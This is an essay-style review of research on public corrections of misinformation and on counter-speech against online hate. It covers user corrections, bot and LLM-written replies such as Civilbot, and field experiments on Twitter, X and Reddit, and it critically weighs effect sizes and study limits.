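In *Observed Correction*, Bode and Vraga (2025) argue that people understand a topic more accurately after watching someone correct a false claim about it directly and in public. They also argue that correction can work at the scale of social media because any user can correct a false claim. They draw on eleven experiments, seven surveys, and dozens of interviews with people ranging from ordinary users to fact-checkers and platform staff.

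According to Bode and Vraga, the main obstacle to correction is that many people value it but hesitate to do it themselves. Professional fact-checkers and health communicators hesitate too, and they also have limited time and money. Bode and Vraga want platforms to promote corrections and protect the people who write them, and they want experts to publish evidence that ordinary users can easily find and share.

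Corrections seem to be fairly common. For *Value for Correction* (2021), Bode and Vraga surveyed 1,094 Americans in March 2020. About 57 percent of those who regularly used social media said they had seen someone share misinformation about COVID-19 in the past week. Of these, 51 percent had seen someone corrected and 35 percent had corrected someone themselves. About 69 percent of regular users thought people should respond to misinformation, although 53 percent thought that responding encourages trolling. The figures rely on respondents' own judgement of what was misinformation, so some of the posts they corrected may have been true.

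### Why some studies find smaller effects

Altay, Andı and colleagues (2025), in *The small effects of short user corrections on misinformation*, are less optimistic. In March 2021, they showed nine real Facebook posts about COVID-19, six of them false, to 1,000 people in each of Brazil, India and the United Kingdom. A control group saw the posts without comments. The others saw a short user comment correcting four of the false posts, and for half of these people the comment also linked to a news organisation's fact-check. Participants rated the accuracy of each claim on a four-point scale and said how likely they were to share the post.

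The corrections reduced belief and willingness to share by 0.01 to 0.07 points in the UK, 0.07 to 0.11 in Brazil and 0.07 to 0.17 in India. Only the Indian participants who saw a fact-check link showed statistically significant changes. Corrections had no detectable effect on how people rated the other posts, so they did not seem to make readers more suspicious in general.

*Social corrections act as a double-edged sword* (Stoeckel, Stöckli and colleagues, 2024) seems to contradict this. The researchers ran similar experiments with 6,621 people in the UK, Italy and Germany, using posts on subjects such as health, climate change and migration. Some posts had no comments, and others had a comment disputing them. The researchers strengthened some of these comments with extra likes, further critical comments or a fact-check link. Eight of the nine versions they tested significantly reduced belief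 in false posts.

On a common scale, the two sets of results are much closer than they sound.

| Experiment | Reply | What the comparison group saw | Drop in belief, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bode and Vraga's Zika experiment | Two users with links | No false post | 7.5 |
| Tang and colleagues, US | One bot | No false post | 6.8 |
| Tang and colleagues, US | One user | No false post | 2.0 |
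| Altay and colleagues, UK | One user | False post alone | 0.3 to 2.3 |
| Altay and colleagues, Brazil | One user | False post alone | 2.7 to 3.3 |
| Altay and colleagues, India | One user | False post alone | 2.7 to 5.3 |
| Stoeckel and colleagues, UK | One user | False post alone | 3.3 to 4.3 |
| Stoeckel and colleagues, Italy | One or more users | False post alone | 1.0 to 4.0 |
| Stoeckel and colleagues, Germany | One or more users | False post alone | 3.3 to 5.3 |

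Both teams mostly found a drop of a few points. Stoeckel and colleagues had about twice as many participants per country, and each participant saw some posts with critical comments and some without. This let them detect smaller effects, so similar drops were more often statistically significant in their study.

The Zika result is larger, but its confidence interval of 1 to 14 points includes most of the later estimates. The sample was 136 students, so chance could account for much of the difference.

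Starting beliefs probably explain some of the rest. The British participants in Altay and colleagues' study rated the false claims at only about 0.85 on a scale from 0 to 3, so a correction could hardly lower their belief further. The hot-bath experiment had the same problem. But Brazilians started near the middle of the scale and still moved by only about 3 points.

Altay and colleagues suggest that longer corrections might work better. Length can't explain the difference between the two British results, though, because Stoeckel and colleagues also used short comments, such as "Well, this is a blatant lie". Neither team tested a detailed explanation of why a claim was wrong.

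Tone doesn't seem to matter much either. Stoeckel and colleagues used comments from real social media users, so many were rude, but they still reduced belief. Researchers who have tested tone advise people to correct others in whatever tone they find comfortable, as long as they supply facts.

Later studies have given little support to the early finding that users need to cite a source when correcting someone. In Altay and colleagues' combined data, adding a link lowered belief by a further 0.05 points on the four-point scale, a statistically insignificant difference. Stoeckel and colleagues found no consistent benefit from links. Participants in both studies saw the links but couldn't open them, so the experiments could not measure any effect of reading the fact-check.

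There is less evidence on topic and platform. Stoeckel and colleagues found that effects varied little between topics. The Zika experiment and Altay and colleagues' study both used Facebook posts, so platform alone can't explain their different results.

### When the post is true

If a few dismissive words can make people doubt a false post, they might also make people doubt a true one. Vraga and Bode tested this in *Correcting What's True* by comparing groups that totaled 821 American students. They chose two health stories that people in a pre-test had found about equally implausible. One, that a tick bite can make people allergic to red meat, is true. They classed the other, that fluoride in drinking water lowers intelligence, as false.

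In replies under the story, two users either both called it completely true or both called it completely false. Both linked to fact-checks whose headlines gave no clear verdict. Students who saw the sceptical replies believed the story less than those who saw the supportive ones, and the difference was about the same for both stories. The comparison did not include a group that saw no replies, so it can't separate the effect of the sceptical replies from that of the supportive ones.

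Calling the story "bogus" while sharing it had no such effect. Students believed it just as much as when the poster endorsed it, and about a third of those who saw the sceptical version later said the poster had called the story true. Replying to a post that makes a claim is therefore a better way to debunk it than sharing the claim with a disclaimer.

Stoeckel and colleagues found the same problem with true posts on a wider range of subjects. Comments that wrongly disputed true news reduced belief in it by about 2 to 6 points out of 100, which was not significantly different from the effect of comments disputing false news. In Germany, the comments still reduced belief when the post displayed the logo of a news outlet, such as the public broadcaster's programme *tagesschau*.

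*The Power of the Crowd*, a short book by Stöckel, Stöckli and colleagues (2025), suggests that readers respond mainly to a denial coming after the claim, and much less to its argument or author. The researchers think people skim both the post and the comments, so whatever they read last influences them most. Psychologists call this a recency effect, and a similar advantage for the second speaker could affect debates between AI systems.

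The researchers argue by ruling out other explanations. Links should have helped if readers cared about credibility, and extra likes or comments should have helped if readers wanted to agree with the majority, but neither did. If readers wanted to agree with the majority, people who are easily influenced by others should also have moved more, but in Britain they moved less. If readers were weighing the comments carefully, people who do well on puzzles with a tempting wrong answer should have responded more strongly, but they did not do so consistently.

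This is suggestive, but none of the experiments put the comment before the post, so they did not test the effect of order. Some of the signals of other users' support were also weak. British participants rated that support at 2.77 out of 5 when a comment had 10 likes and 3.02 when the same comment had 184. If people barely notice extra likes, the lack of an effect is weak evidence about whether they follow the majority.

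A less dismal explanation is that someone who knows nothing about ticks has some reason to doubt a story when a stranger disputes it, as long as strangers dispute false stories more often than true ones. Stöckel and colleagues cite research suggesting that comments on false news express disbelief more often than comments on true news. Even a careful reader might then become slightly more doubtful in both cases.

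The two explanations have different implications for a bot that replies to everything. If people follow the latest denial, the bot could reduce belief in every post it disputes, true or false. If people treat an objection as a sign that a post may be false, that sign is no longer informative once every post has one. Readers who notice this may ignore the bot, and perhaps human objectors as well.

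A bot that posts AI-written fact-checks needs to be very accurate, because most news on social media is true. Suppose it checks 10,000 posts, of which 500 are false. It disputes 90 percent of the false posts, or 450, and wrongly disputes 5 percent of the true ones, or 475. If each reply has the same effect, the bot will mislead slightly more readers than it helps. If it wrongly disputes only 1 percent of the true posts, or 95, it will do much more good than harm.

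Human correctors also make this mistake, and those who correct others most often may not be the best informed. In a German survey of nearly 3,800 people reported in *The Power of the Crowd*, 42 percent of those most hostile to experts said they often corrected posts they thought were false, compared with 16 percent of those most favourable to experts.

### What happens when nobody has to read the reply

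Participants in these experiments had agreed to read what researchers showed them, often for money or course credit, and the replies appeared directly under the posts. On a real platform, people may scroll past the post, never open the comments, or see a different comment first.

In the tick and fluoride experiment, students had to spend at least 15 seconds on the feed, but only 41 percent could say afterwards whether the replies had called the story true or false. The replies had similar effects among the 156 students who remembered both the poster's and the repliers' positions, so poor memory doesn't undermine the main result. The poor recall does suggest that replies would be less memorable on a real feed, which has no minimum reading time.

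Participants also answer direct questions immediately after reading, usually about the claim they have just seen someone dispute. Altay and colleagues point out that asking about accuracy makes people think about accuracy, which they might not do while scrolling. Some participants may also guess what the researchers hope to find. Walster and Festinger reduced both problems in their smoking experiment by asking their questions a week later, in an apparently unrelated survey.

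With those cautions, the results can replace one of the invented numbers in the hospital example, the half-point shift among people who read the reply. A 3-point shift, typical of the larger experiments, would change the total from −25 to +475. The reply would then do good even if only a tenth of the thread's 2,000 viewers read it.

But the total also depends on the 300 extra viewers the reply attracts. If the false post moves each of them 5 points the wrong way, as the obscure claims in Ecker and colleagues' second experiment did, and only a tenth read the reply and recover 3 of those points, the total falls to −815. If the post has no effect on them, the total rises to +685. The hot-bath post and the second claim about the HPV vaccine barely changed participants' beliefs, which supports the higher figure, though most participants already doubted both claims.

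## Experiments on people who see hate speech answered

Suppose the man in the hospital thread had written that a particular ethnic group is filthy and doesn't deserve treatment. A reply couldn't rebut that with admission figures, because he would be expressing contempt more than making a factual claim. But it could still make onlookers see such posts as less acceptable, make them more willing to object themselves, or improve how they feel about the group.

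These changes don't have to occur together. An onlooker who already detests the post has little prejudice to lose, but might learn from the reply that it is safe to object. Another might perceive a stronger norm against such posts, yet do less about this one because she thinks somebody has already dealt with it.

Drawing extra readers to a hateful post may harm some of them. Zapata, Sulik and colleagues (2024), in *Bystanders’ collective responses set the norm against hate speech*, cite research linking exposure to hate speech with desensitisation and stronger prejudice.

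### Four kinds of reply

*Tackling hate speech online* (Jia and Schumann, 2025) measured what onlookers intended to do after reading a reply to hate speech. In July 2022 the researchers recruited 250 adults in the UK and analysed answers from 246. Participants saw a screenshot of a Twitter thread in which one user answered another with an anti-Chinese insult. In four of the five groups, a third user then replied by explaining why the insult was wrong, calling on others to step in, changing the subject, or abusing the person who wrote it. The fifth group saw no reply to the insult.

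Participants rated how likely they were to take eight actions, from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (very likely). The averages for four of the actions were:

| Reply shown | Ignore the tweets | Report the insult | Comfort the person insulted | Try to educate the author |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.62 | 3.70 | 2.52 | 2.04 |
| Explains why it is wrong | 4.10 | 3.22 | 2.76 | 2.14 |
| Calls on others | 3.45 | 3.71 | 2.76 | 2.10 |
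| Changes the subject | 4.16 | 3.60 | 2.76 | 1.84 |
| Abuses the author | 3.94 | 3.30 | 2.34 | 1.75 |

Jia and Schumann planned nine comparisons with the group that saw no reply, and only one was statistically significant. People who saw someone change the subject were more inclined to ignore the insult, by 0.54 points (0.56 SD). Jia and Schumann suggest that changing the subject signals that the incident isn't serious.

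That explanation is shaky, because people who read an explanation of why the insult was wrong were almost as inclined to ignore it (4.10, against 4.16). They differed from the no-reply group by about 0.47 SD, but this was not one of the nine planned comparisons. Several kinds of reply may make onlookers feel that someone else is handling the matter. The result for changing the subject (p = 0.007) would narrowly miss significance after correcting for all nine tests, so it needs to be replicated before anyone designs a bot around it.

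The null results are weak evidence too. With about 50 people in each group, the planned tests could reliably detect only effects of roughly 0.57 SD or more, which is larger than most effects of corrections on belief. There was also almost no bad behaviour to reduce, since the average intention to share the insult or post something similar was below 1.5 out of 5 in every group. Each kind of reply had only one example, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the strategy from the effect of the wording.

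### What onlookers take to be normal

Other experiments looked at norms more directly. Álvarez-Benjumea and Winter (2018), in *Normative change and culture of hate*, recorded what people actually wrote. They built a German-language forum where 180 paid participants commented on pictures about feminism, LGBT rights, refugees and poverty. Each participant first saw comments that earlier users had left:

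- In the baseline version, two comments were friendly, two neutral and two hostile.
- In the "censored" version, the hostile comments were missing, and nothing showed that anyone had removed them.
- In the "extremely censored" version, participants saw three friendly comments and nothing else.
- In the counter-speech version, the hostile comments stayed up with replies such as "this is a prejudiced judgment".

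Participants were significantly less likely to write hateful comments in the moderately censored version than in the baseline. Álvarez-Benjumea and Winter conclude that people may be guided more by what others do than by what others approve of.

This is a problem for counter-speech, because a reply leaves the hateful post in place. Onlookers learn that somebody objects to such posts, but also that people on the forum write them. However, the experiment may have been slightly unfair to counter-speech, because it made room for the two replies by showing one friendly and one neutral comment instead of two of each, which left fewer examples of ordinary good behaviour in the thread.

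Replies may be better at prompting further replies. *Sanctioning hate*, a conference abstract, describes a series of experiments in which few participants spontaneously objected to hateful posts. Seeing that earlier participants had objected strongly encouraged them to do the same. Telling people beforehand that hate was inappropriate didn't help, and may have made them less willing to object. The researchers also measured beliefs about norms, and found that the rise in objections went with a stronger sense that hate speech was inappropriate, but not with a stronger sense that punishing it was acceptable. The abstract gives no sample sizes or effect sizes, so it is hard to judge how strong the evidence is.

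The result is at least plausible. According to the Dangerous Speech Project's *Research Review*, people need less confidence in their own opinion to join in after seeing someone else dissent. They also expect less retaliation when they are not the only one objecting.

But one objector may not be enough to make abuse seem less harmful. Zapata and colleagues showed British participants cartoons of a white person shouting racist abuse at a dark-skinned person in public. In the first experiment, 329 people rated how harmful each incident was. Their ratings did not depend on whether a lone bystander objected or kept quiet, but they did depend on how a group of three behaved. In the second experiment, with 269 people, the incident seemed less harmful only when all the bystanders objected.

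Zapata and colleagues take this to mean that a collective response shows people which norm is in force. The finding may not carry over to online threads, because the cartoons showed face-to-face incidents and nobody in a thread can see how many people read the post and said nothing. If it does carry over, a single reply will do little by itself, and its value will depend on how many other people it prompts to respond.

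A reply from an openly labelled bot shows onlookers what the platform or the bot's operator disapproves of, but not how many other users agree.

### Civilbot

Wang and colleagues tested such a bot, Civilbot, on onlookers. It posted replies written by OpenAI's GPT-5 on a simulated version of the Chinese question-and-answer site Zhihu. A tag on its username identified it as belonging to the platform.

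The 52 participants were aged 18 to 27, and most were undergraduates. The researchers recruited them through the messaging app WeChat and selected people who used online communities and cared about sensitive issues, but usually stayed silent and did not endorse hate speech. Each session went as follows:

1. The participant picked a question from a pool of 27, covering gender, race, region and occupation.
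2. They read between one and five neutral answers, followed by a real hateful post taken from Zhihu.
3. They rated their confidence in responding to such a post and their wish to join the discussion.
4. Civilbot's reply appeared. They could like it or write their own comment.
5. They answered the same two questions again and rated the reply.

Everyone did this eight times, with a different style of reply each time. The styles covered every combination of three choices: a question or a statement, a friendly or harsh tone, and factual reasoning or an appeal to emotion. A reasoned reply might cite tax data against a claim that immigrants pay no tax, while an emotional one might call the post racist or declare solidarity with the people it attacked. Interviews followed the eight rounds.

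Participants found Civilbot fairly credible (3.33 out of 5) and tended to agree with it (3.31), but rated the strength of its reasons lower (2.84). Many complained that it was formulaic or missed the point.

Reasoned replies scored higher than emotional ones, by about 0.4 SD on argument quality (F = 18.59, p < 0.001) and about 0.5 SD on acceptance, which combined credibility, importance and agreement (F = 24.47, p < 0.001). The advantage in quality depended on tone. It was about 0.7 SD for friendly replies but only 0.2 SD, which was not statistically significant, for harsh ones.

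Part of the trouble with emotional replies was that a machine had written them. When the bot declared solidarity, one participant said, "I don't care who it stands with; it's just typing words". Several participants were uneasy about a machine attacking a person, although their own comments under the hateful posts tended to be harsh. A bot therefore can't simply copy what works for people who answer hate speech.

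Participants' confidence and willingness to join in, however, did not differ significantly between reasoned and emotional replies (p = 0.45), friendly and harsh ones (p = 0.20), or questions and statements (p = 0.92). Wang and colleagues nevertheless write that a positive tone "enhanced confidence in countering and willingness to participate". Their interviews lend this some support, but their significance tests do not.

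The interviews do help to explain why the average effect on behaviour was so small. Participants described four reactions, depending on how well the bot had argued and on whether this drew them in or put them off:

| | Onlooker does more | Onlooker does less |
|---|---|---|
| **Bot argues well** | Guidance: it supplies ideas and makes joining in easier | Substitution: it says what needs saying, so the onlooker can stay out |
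| **Bot argues badly** | Reverse motivation: the onlooker steps in to do it properly | Negative modelling: the onlooker concludes that the task is too hard |

After reading a reply about prejudice against Koreans, one participant thought of examples for their own comment. Others were relieved that they could click "like" and avoid a confrontation. One felt lost when the bot did badly on a subject it presumably had more information about than they did, while another wanted to comment because the bot had "missed the point". Wang and colleagues think these reactions differed because confident people correct a weak reply and less confident people withdraw.

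If they are right, a better bot might not produce more human counter-speech, because it would give some people ideas and others an excuse to keep quiet. The interviews can't show which reaction is more common, and the balance probably varies between communities. People who like the bot's reply instead of writing their own still make opposition to the post more visible, so this substitution isn't clearly a failure.

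The study has serious limits as a test of whether onlookers change their minds:

- The participants were a convenience sample who already opposed hate speech. One said Civilbot's greatest value was "helping neutral people realize the truth", but the researchers had not recruited neutral people.
- Nobody saw a hateful post without a reply. Wang and colleagues report a modest rise in confidence and willingness after the reply, but answering the same question twice could produce one, which is why the backfire researchers needed a test-retest control.
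- The researchers compared all eight styles with one another without correcting for the number of tests, so some of those differences are probably chance. They describe these comparisons as exploratory.
- Five of the seven questions asked what participants thought of the reply. None asked what they thought of the group under attack.
- A researcher was present, and at least one participant kept quiet because of the lack of privacy.

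Several participants also warned against answering every hateful post. They wanted the bot to reply only to posts that were already getting a lot of attention, which would also limit the harm from drawing new readers to obscure ones.

### Rating a reply as persuasive

In a much larger study, *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech*, Cima, Miaschi and colleagues (2026) used versions of Llama 2, an LLM from 2023, to answer 128 toxic comments from political forums on Reddit. Some versions received only the comment. Others also received earlier messages in the thread or the commenter's previous posts, or had extra training on Reddit conversations or examples of counter-speech.

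Nearly 4,800 people then rated a selection of the replies on how likely each was to persuade the comment's author to return in a more civil manner, and how likely it was to steer the wider conversation back to civility. The raters were onlookers in the sense that they read an exchange between other people. But they were predicting other people's reactions, and nobody measured whether their own views had changed.

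In one of the two experiments, raters thought a reply was more likely to persuade the author if the model had seen both the thread and the author's history. Ratings for the wider conversation, which are more relevant to onlookers, did not show a statistically significant improvement. Cima and colleagues say that the ratings are not direct evidence of persuasion. They also cite a field experiment in which replies tailored to the hateful post made its author more toxic.

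The raters agreed little with one another, and they may have been rewarding a familiar style. The three versions without extra training, including the two rated highest, wrote like moderators, and 90 percent of their replies contained at least one stock moderation phrase. A rater can recognise that a reply sounds like proper moderation without feeling differently about the subject.

Raters also judged angry replies less persuasive. Yet in Stoeckel and colleagues' experiments on corrections, which measured readers' own beliefs, rude comments still corrected those beliefs. Those experiments were about facts, so the comparison is loose, but it shows how a reply could be rated less persuasive and still change what readers believe.

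*Designing Psychologically Grounded Artificial Intelligence for Supporting Bystander-Based Cyberaggression Intervention* (2026) has the same gap and used far fewer raters. The researchers collected about 1,000 aggressive posts and prepared three replies to each. The first was a fixed reminder of Reddit's rules. The second came from GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, with a one-line instruction to write a bystander's response. The third came from AllyGPT, which was the same model with detailed guidance based on psychological research.

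Three trained psychology students rated the replies from 1 to 5, with one student rating each reply. The simple instruction averaged 3.83 for the likelihood of changing the aggressor's behaviour, AllyGPT 3.45 and the rules reminder 3.06. The three ranked in the same order for how favourably other users would view the reply (4.14, 3.98 and 3.50).

With 996 posts in the final analysis, these differences are highly statistically significant. But the large number of posts only makes the averages more precise for these three students. It is little evidence of how other readers would rate the replies, and no evidence of whether the replies would change them. Ratings like these can't replace an experiment, but they are an easy way to discard bad replies before running one.

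### The group under attack

Some onlookers belong to the group the post insults. A reply might matter to them even if it persuades nobody, because it shows that someone is on their side.

About half of Jia and Schumann's participants were of Chinese origin, and the insult was anti-Chinese. The analysis pools them with the other participants, so a reply could have encouraged one group and discouraged the other without changing the average. Jia and Schumann also cite a 2021 study of Muslim onlookers by Obermaier, Schmuck and Saleem as evidence that counter-speech against Islamophobic posts tends to prompt more counter-speech.

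The closest evidence here on how other onlookers feel about the group comes from the Civilbot interviews. One participant at first believed a hateful post and felt angry at Koreans, then calmed down after reading the reply. Another said a reply about nurses had reminded them of nurses' work during the pandemic and made them see how unfair the post was. Counter-speakers hope for changes like these, but the evidence is two people's recollections, given to the researchers who had built the bot.

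A proper test would randomly assign people to see a hateful post with or without a reply, then ask them about the group the post attacked some days later in a survey that seemed unrelated, as Walster and Festinger did with smoking. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a shift of 0.1 standard deviations, it would need about 1,600 people in each condition, roughly thirty times as many as Jia and Schumann had.

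## Field experiments with automated replies on live platforms

The experiments described so far used recruited participants who knew they were in a study. In a field experiment on social media, researchers usually reply to strangers and watch what those strangers do. Nobody has to read the reply or fill in a questionnaire, so the results are a better guide to how people ordinarily use a platform. But researchers can count only what the platform lets them see, such as posts, deletions, likes and votes.

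### Replies written in advance

In the early experiments, researchers wrote a few messages in advance and sent them regardless of what the person had posted. Kevin Munger (2017) used this method against racist harassment on Twitter, and Alexandra Siegel and Vivienne Badaan (2020) used it against sectarian hate speech. Both experiments studied how the replier's identity and standing changed the effect. Bär, Maarouf and Feuerriegel (2024), in *Generative AI may backfire for counterspeech*, summarise the results as encouraging. Replies appealing to empathy reduced racist abuse, and reminders of social norms reduced religious hate.

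Hangartner and colleagues (2021) compared several common kinds of reply to xenophobic tweets. The most promising kind came from someone who seemed to belong to the sender's own group and described how such tweets affect the people they target. Senders who received these replies were more likely to delete their tweets.

Gennaro, Derksen and colleagues (2025) ran a follow-up between November 2021 and January 2022, reported in *Counterspeech encouraging users to adopt the perspective of minority groups*. They found xenophobic tweets by users who were probably in the United States and randomly chose which ones got a reply. People posted the replies within a day, using six accounts. Each account had a distant silhouette as its picture, a history of harmless posts and about 900 purchased followers.

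Three kinds of reply asked senders to see things from the other side. One asked them to imagine being a member of the group and reading the tweet. Another asked them to remember the last time someone had attacked them on Twitter. The third said that a friend or colleague from the group had received tweets like this and been hurt by them. A fourth expressed disapproval of the language. The researchers followed 2,102 senders for four weeks.

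| Reply | Senders who deleted the tweet | Xenophobic share of later tweets | Average likes on the tweet | Average retweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.1% | 0.6% | 1.98 | 0.28 |
| Disapproval | 6.6% | 0.3% | 1.50 | 0.10 |
| Any of the three perspective replies | 8.7% | 0.3% | 0.91 | 0.14 |

The perspective replies increased deletions by 0.14 SD (p = 0.003), or one extra deletion for every 28 replies. Deletions also affect onlookers, because people who arrive later won't see the tweet. The fall in later xenophobic tweets was not statistically significant, and neither was any effect of the disapproving reply.

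Likes and retweets come from other users, so they give some indication of how onlookers reacted. Tweets with a perspective reply got fewer than half as many likes as tweets without a reply. The p-value was 0.040, or 0.080 after adjusting for the number of tests, so this is suggestive evidence. The difference in retweets could easily be chance.

Gennaro and colleagues counted a deleted tweet as having no likes, which explains only a small part of the drop in likes. There were only 3.6 extra deletions per hundred tweets, so each of those tweets would have needed about 30 likes to account for the whole difference. The researchers found much the same pattern after reducing the influence of extreme values, so the drop is probably not due to a few popular tweets distorting the averages.

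Why people stopped clicking "like" is less clear. The reply may have changed their minds, or made them reluctant to be seen endorsing the tweet. Twitter may also have shown the tweet to fewer people. The experiment had no group that received an irrelevant reply, because Gennaro and colleagues feared that neutral replies would bring hateful tweets more attention. Without such a group, researchers cannot separate the effect of the message from the effect of having any reply.

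The senders wrote 418 answers to the replies. Two members of the research team classed 13 as apologetic, 225 as neutral and 180 as attacks or restatements of the original message. Onlookers would have seen far more defiant answers than apologies, even though the replies had made senders more likely to delete their tweets.

### Replies written by a language model

Podolak, Łukasik and colleagues (2023) call their study, *LLM generated responses to mitigate the impact of hate speech*, the first real-life A/B test (a randomised comparison on a live service) of LLM counter-speech. They posted 753 automatically generated replies under tweets attacking Ukrainian refugees in Poland. The replies reduced other users' engagement with the tweets, by more than 20 percent for tweets with at least ten views.

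Bär and colleagues object that views and likes are secondary outcomes, which can't show whether counter-speech reduces hate speech. That objection is fair if the aim is to reform the people who post it. For studying onlookers, views and likes are more relevant than the poster's behavior, although they don't measure what anyone thinks.

In both experiments, engagement with the hateful post fell, which is some evidence against the worry that a reply will attract extra viewers to it. More people could still have seen the posts while fewer liked them, but retweets, a main way for a tweet to reach new readers, didn't rise in Gennaro and colleagues' experiment. If the reply in the hospital thread attracted nobody new, the earlier total would rise from +475 to +595. Twitter's ranking rules have changed since these experiments, so the results may not hold on X today.

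Xenophobic tweets that went unanswered got an average of about two likes and a quarter of a retweet. If likes are any guide to readership, a bot that answers every hateful tweet will post most of its replies where there are hardly any onlookers.

Bär and colleagues ran the first field experiment to test whether tailored LLM replies change the behaviour of people who post hate speech. In June and July 2024 they searched X for hateful posts, checked them by hand and randomly assigned the posters to five groups. One group got no reply. Two groups got prewritten messages, one appealing to empathy and the other warning that such posts can damage a person's reputation and career. The other two got empathetic or warning replies that Llama 3 70B, an open LLM from Meta, had written for each post.

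The researchers instructed the model to write two or three short sentences, 30 to 40 words in all, in a respectful tone. Accounts with unisex English names posted the replies and didn't reveal that an LLM had written any of them. The researchers then tracked 2,664 users for two weeks. They used one program to count hateful posts and another, Google's Perspective, to score how toxic each user's language was before and after the reply.

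| Reply | Users who deleted the post | Hateful posts in the next two weeks | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.1% | 9.07 | +3.4% |
| Prewritten, empathy | 3.9% | 9.20 | +3.0% |
| Prewritten, warning | 7.7% | 8.04 | +1.9% |
| LLM, empathy | 3.7% | 8.18 | +9.7% |
| LLM, warning | 5.2% | 9.16 | +4.5% |

Only the prewritten warning significantly reduced hateful posts, by about one per user (p = 0.022). Neither LLM reply had a clear benefit.

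The evidence that LLM replies backfire is weaker than the title suggests. Users who received the LLM's empathetic messages were 2.9 percentage points less likely to delete their posts than users who received no reply, after adjusting for differences between users (p = 0.035). But the prewritten empathetic messages had almost the same effect, at 2.6 points (p = 0.055). The backfire may therefore come from the empathy, or from getting any reply, rather than from the LLM.

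The rest of the evidence comes from comparing LLM replies with prewritten ones. Users who got the LLM's warning wrote 0.84 more hateful posts than those who got the prewritten warning (p = 0.032). Toxicity rose by 2.8 percentage points more after the LLM's empathetic reply than after the prewritten one (p = 0.048). But these comparisons don't show that the LLM's replies made users behave worse than they would have with no reply. Users who got the LLM's warning wrote 9.16 hateful posts on average, almost exactly as many as users who got no reply.

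There are statistical reasons for caution too. Bär and colleagues made six comparisons on each of three outcomes, or 18 tests. Four had p-values below 0.05, when chance alone would produce about one, but none would remain significant after a standard correction for multiple tests. The toxicity gap between the two empathetic replies also shrinks from 6.8 points in the raw averages to 2.8 after adjustment. Adjustments normally change little in a randomised experiment, so the toxicity outcome is probably very noisy.

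If the LLM replies really were worse, there are several possible reasons:

- **Users recognised a machine.** Bär and colleagues favour this explanation. They cite research suggesting that people are more likely to identify tailored text as AI-written, and that they react badly to empathy from an AI. The experiment recorded only what users posted, so it can't show whether they noticed.
- **Tailoring itself annoyed them.** A reply that discusses the details of a post may feel more like a personal accusation than a stock phrase does. No group received tailored replies written by people, so the experiment can't separate the effect of tailoring from the effect of the LLM.
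- **The model wasn't good enough.** Llama 3 is far behind current LLMs. Bär and colleagues also tried GPT-4 and saw no difference in quality, but that model is old now too.

None of this explains why empathy seemed to work for Gennaro and colleagues but not here. Bär and colleagues suggest that X had become more hostile by 2024 and that users faced fewer consequences for abuse. They doubt that their experiment was too small, since it had more participants than the earlier ones. But those participants were divided into five groups of about 530, so the experiment could reliably detect only a rise in deletions of at least around 5 percentage points. Gennaro and colleagues' perspective replies had raised deletions by 3.6 points. A benefit of that size might have gone undetected, though the small groups don't readily explain why deletions fell.

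All three outcomes concern the person who posted the hate speech, so the experiment provides no evidence of how the replies affected onlookers. A tailored reply that irritates its target may still impress the people reading it, and a stock warning about someone's career may strike them as a threat.

### Bots and chatbots on Reddit

*Reducing the rate of personal insults in social media with bystander bots* (Hemphill, Burton and colleagues, 2026) uses "bystander" to mean the bot, which plays a member of the public who steps into an argument. The experiment ran from November 2019 to April 2020, before chatbots like today's existed. Software searched Reddit for personal insults and flagged 26,298 users, of whom 2,955 were assigned to receive an automated reply. The bot chose at random from 35 replies written by the researchers. These used seven strategies, including apologising for the tense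 situation, thanking people for their views, telling them to stop, and posting a humorous image.

Users who got an automated reply were no less likely to post another insult in the following week, although the paper's abstract says that such replies can effectively reduce the rate of insults. The average number of insults that week was 1.14 in the control group and between 1.17 and 1.28 for the seven reply strategies.

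The claim of success depends on a statistical model in which the effect varies with how often someone had posted insults before. Taken at face value, the model predicts about 6 percent more insults from users who had posted none in the previous month, and fewer only from users for whom insults had made up more than about 5 percent of comments. Even among these frequent insulters, the share of insulting comments didn't fall, so Hemphill and colleagues suggest that these users may have become less active without becoming less antisocial.

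Hemphill and colleagues recommend the appreciative replies, such as "I love this sub when we stay friendly" ("sub" means a subreddit, or Reddit forum). Only 269 users received one, and the results were inconsistent, with some signs that recipients became more likely to post another insult.

Onlookers in this experiment voted on the bot's replies, giving the highest scores to humorous images and comments telling everyone to leave the argument alone. These replies scored nearly 3 points higher than apologies, while appreciative replies scored about 1.5 points higher than apologies. The replies onlookers liked best were not the ones the researchers thought worked best on the insulters. The votes measure what onlookers thought of the bot's replies, but not whether the replies changed their opinion of the insult or the person insulted.

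The bot also answered some comments by mistake. When the researchers tested their main detection model, about one in eight of the comments it flagged was not an insult. Half of the comments in that test were insults. Insults are much rarer on Reddit as a whole, so a detector with the same error rates would be wrong about a larger share of the comments it flagged there. The researchers reduced the problem by also requiring that an insulting word be aimed at "you". Other readers would have seen the remaining mistakes.

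Foote, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Taming toxic talk*, tried long conversations instead of single replies. Working with moderators of seven large subreddits, they invited people who had recently had a toxic comment removed to talk to a chatbot. About 12 percent agreed. The researchers randomly assigned these 893 participants either to a chatbot running on GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 or to a control group that had no conversation.

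The conversations were private, so nobody in the community could see a participant back down. This makes the experiment a useful check on the idea that direct targets resist because they would lose face. Many participants did show some willingness to back down. In the first wave, when the chatbot asked about the removed comment, 12 percent of conversations included some self-reflection and 29 percent some hostility. In the second wave, when it asked more general questions about behaviour online, self-reflection rose to 34 percent and hostility fell to 11 percent.

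But over the four weeks after the removal of the original comment, the researchers found no significant effect on the toxicity of participants' comments, on whether moderators removed any more of them, or on how much participants posted. Users who reflected on their behaviour didn't improve measurably more than those who hadn't. Foote and colleagues think the most promising conversations may have been with people who were seldom toxic and so had little room to improve. Users who had been more toxic beforehand were more likely to be hostile to the chatbot.

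Removing the audience was therefore not enough to change behaviour, at least with these chatbots. The experiment didn't measure beliefs, so some participants may have changed their minds without changing their behaviour. An onlooker who saw one of the more thoughtful conversations would probably have concluded that the chatbot had reformed someone, so the way an argument ends can be a poor guide to its effect.

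Oda, Makovi and colleagues (2026), in *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots*, looked at whether the effects of praise, rather than criticism, spread from one user to others. Between April 2025 and January 2026 they selected 2,442 posts and comments on 12 subreddits. Most of the users who had written them received a Reddit award worth a dollar, from an account that looked either human or openly automated. A private message said that the award was for good reasoning, empathy or moral integrity, or that the recipient had won a lottery.

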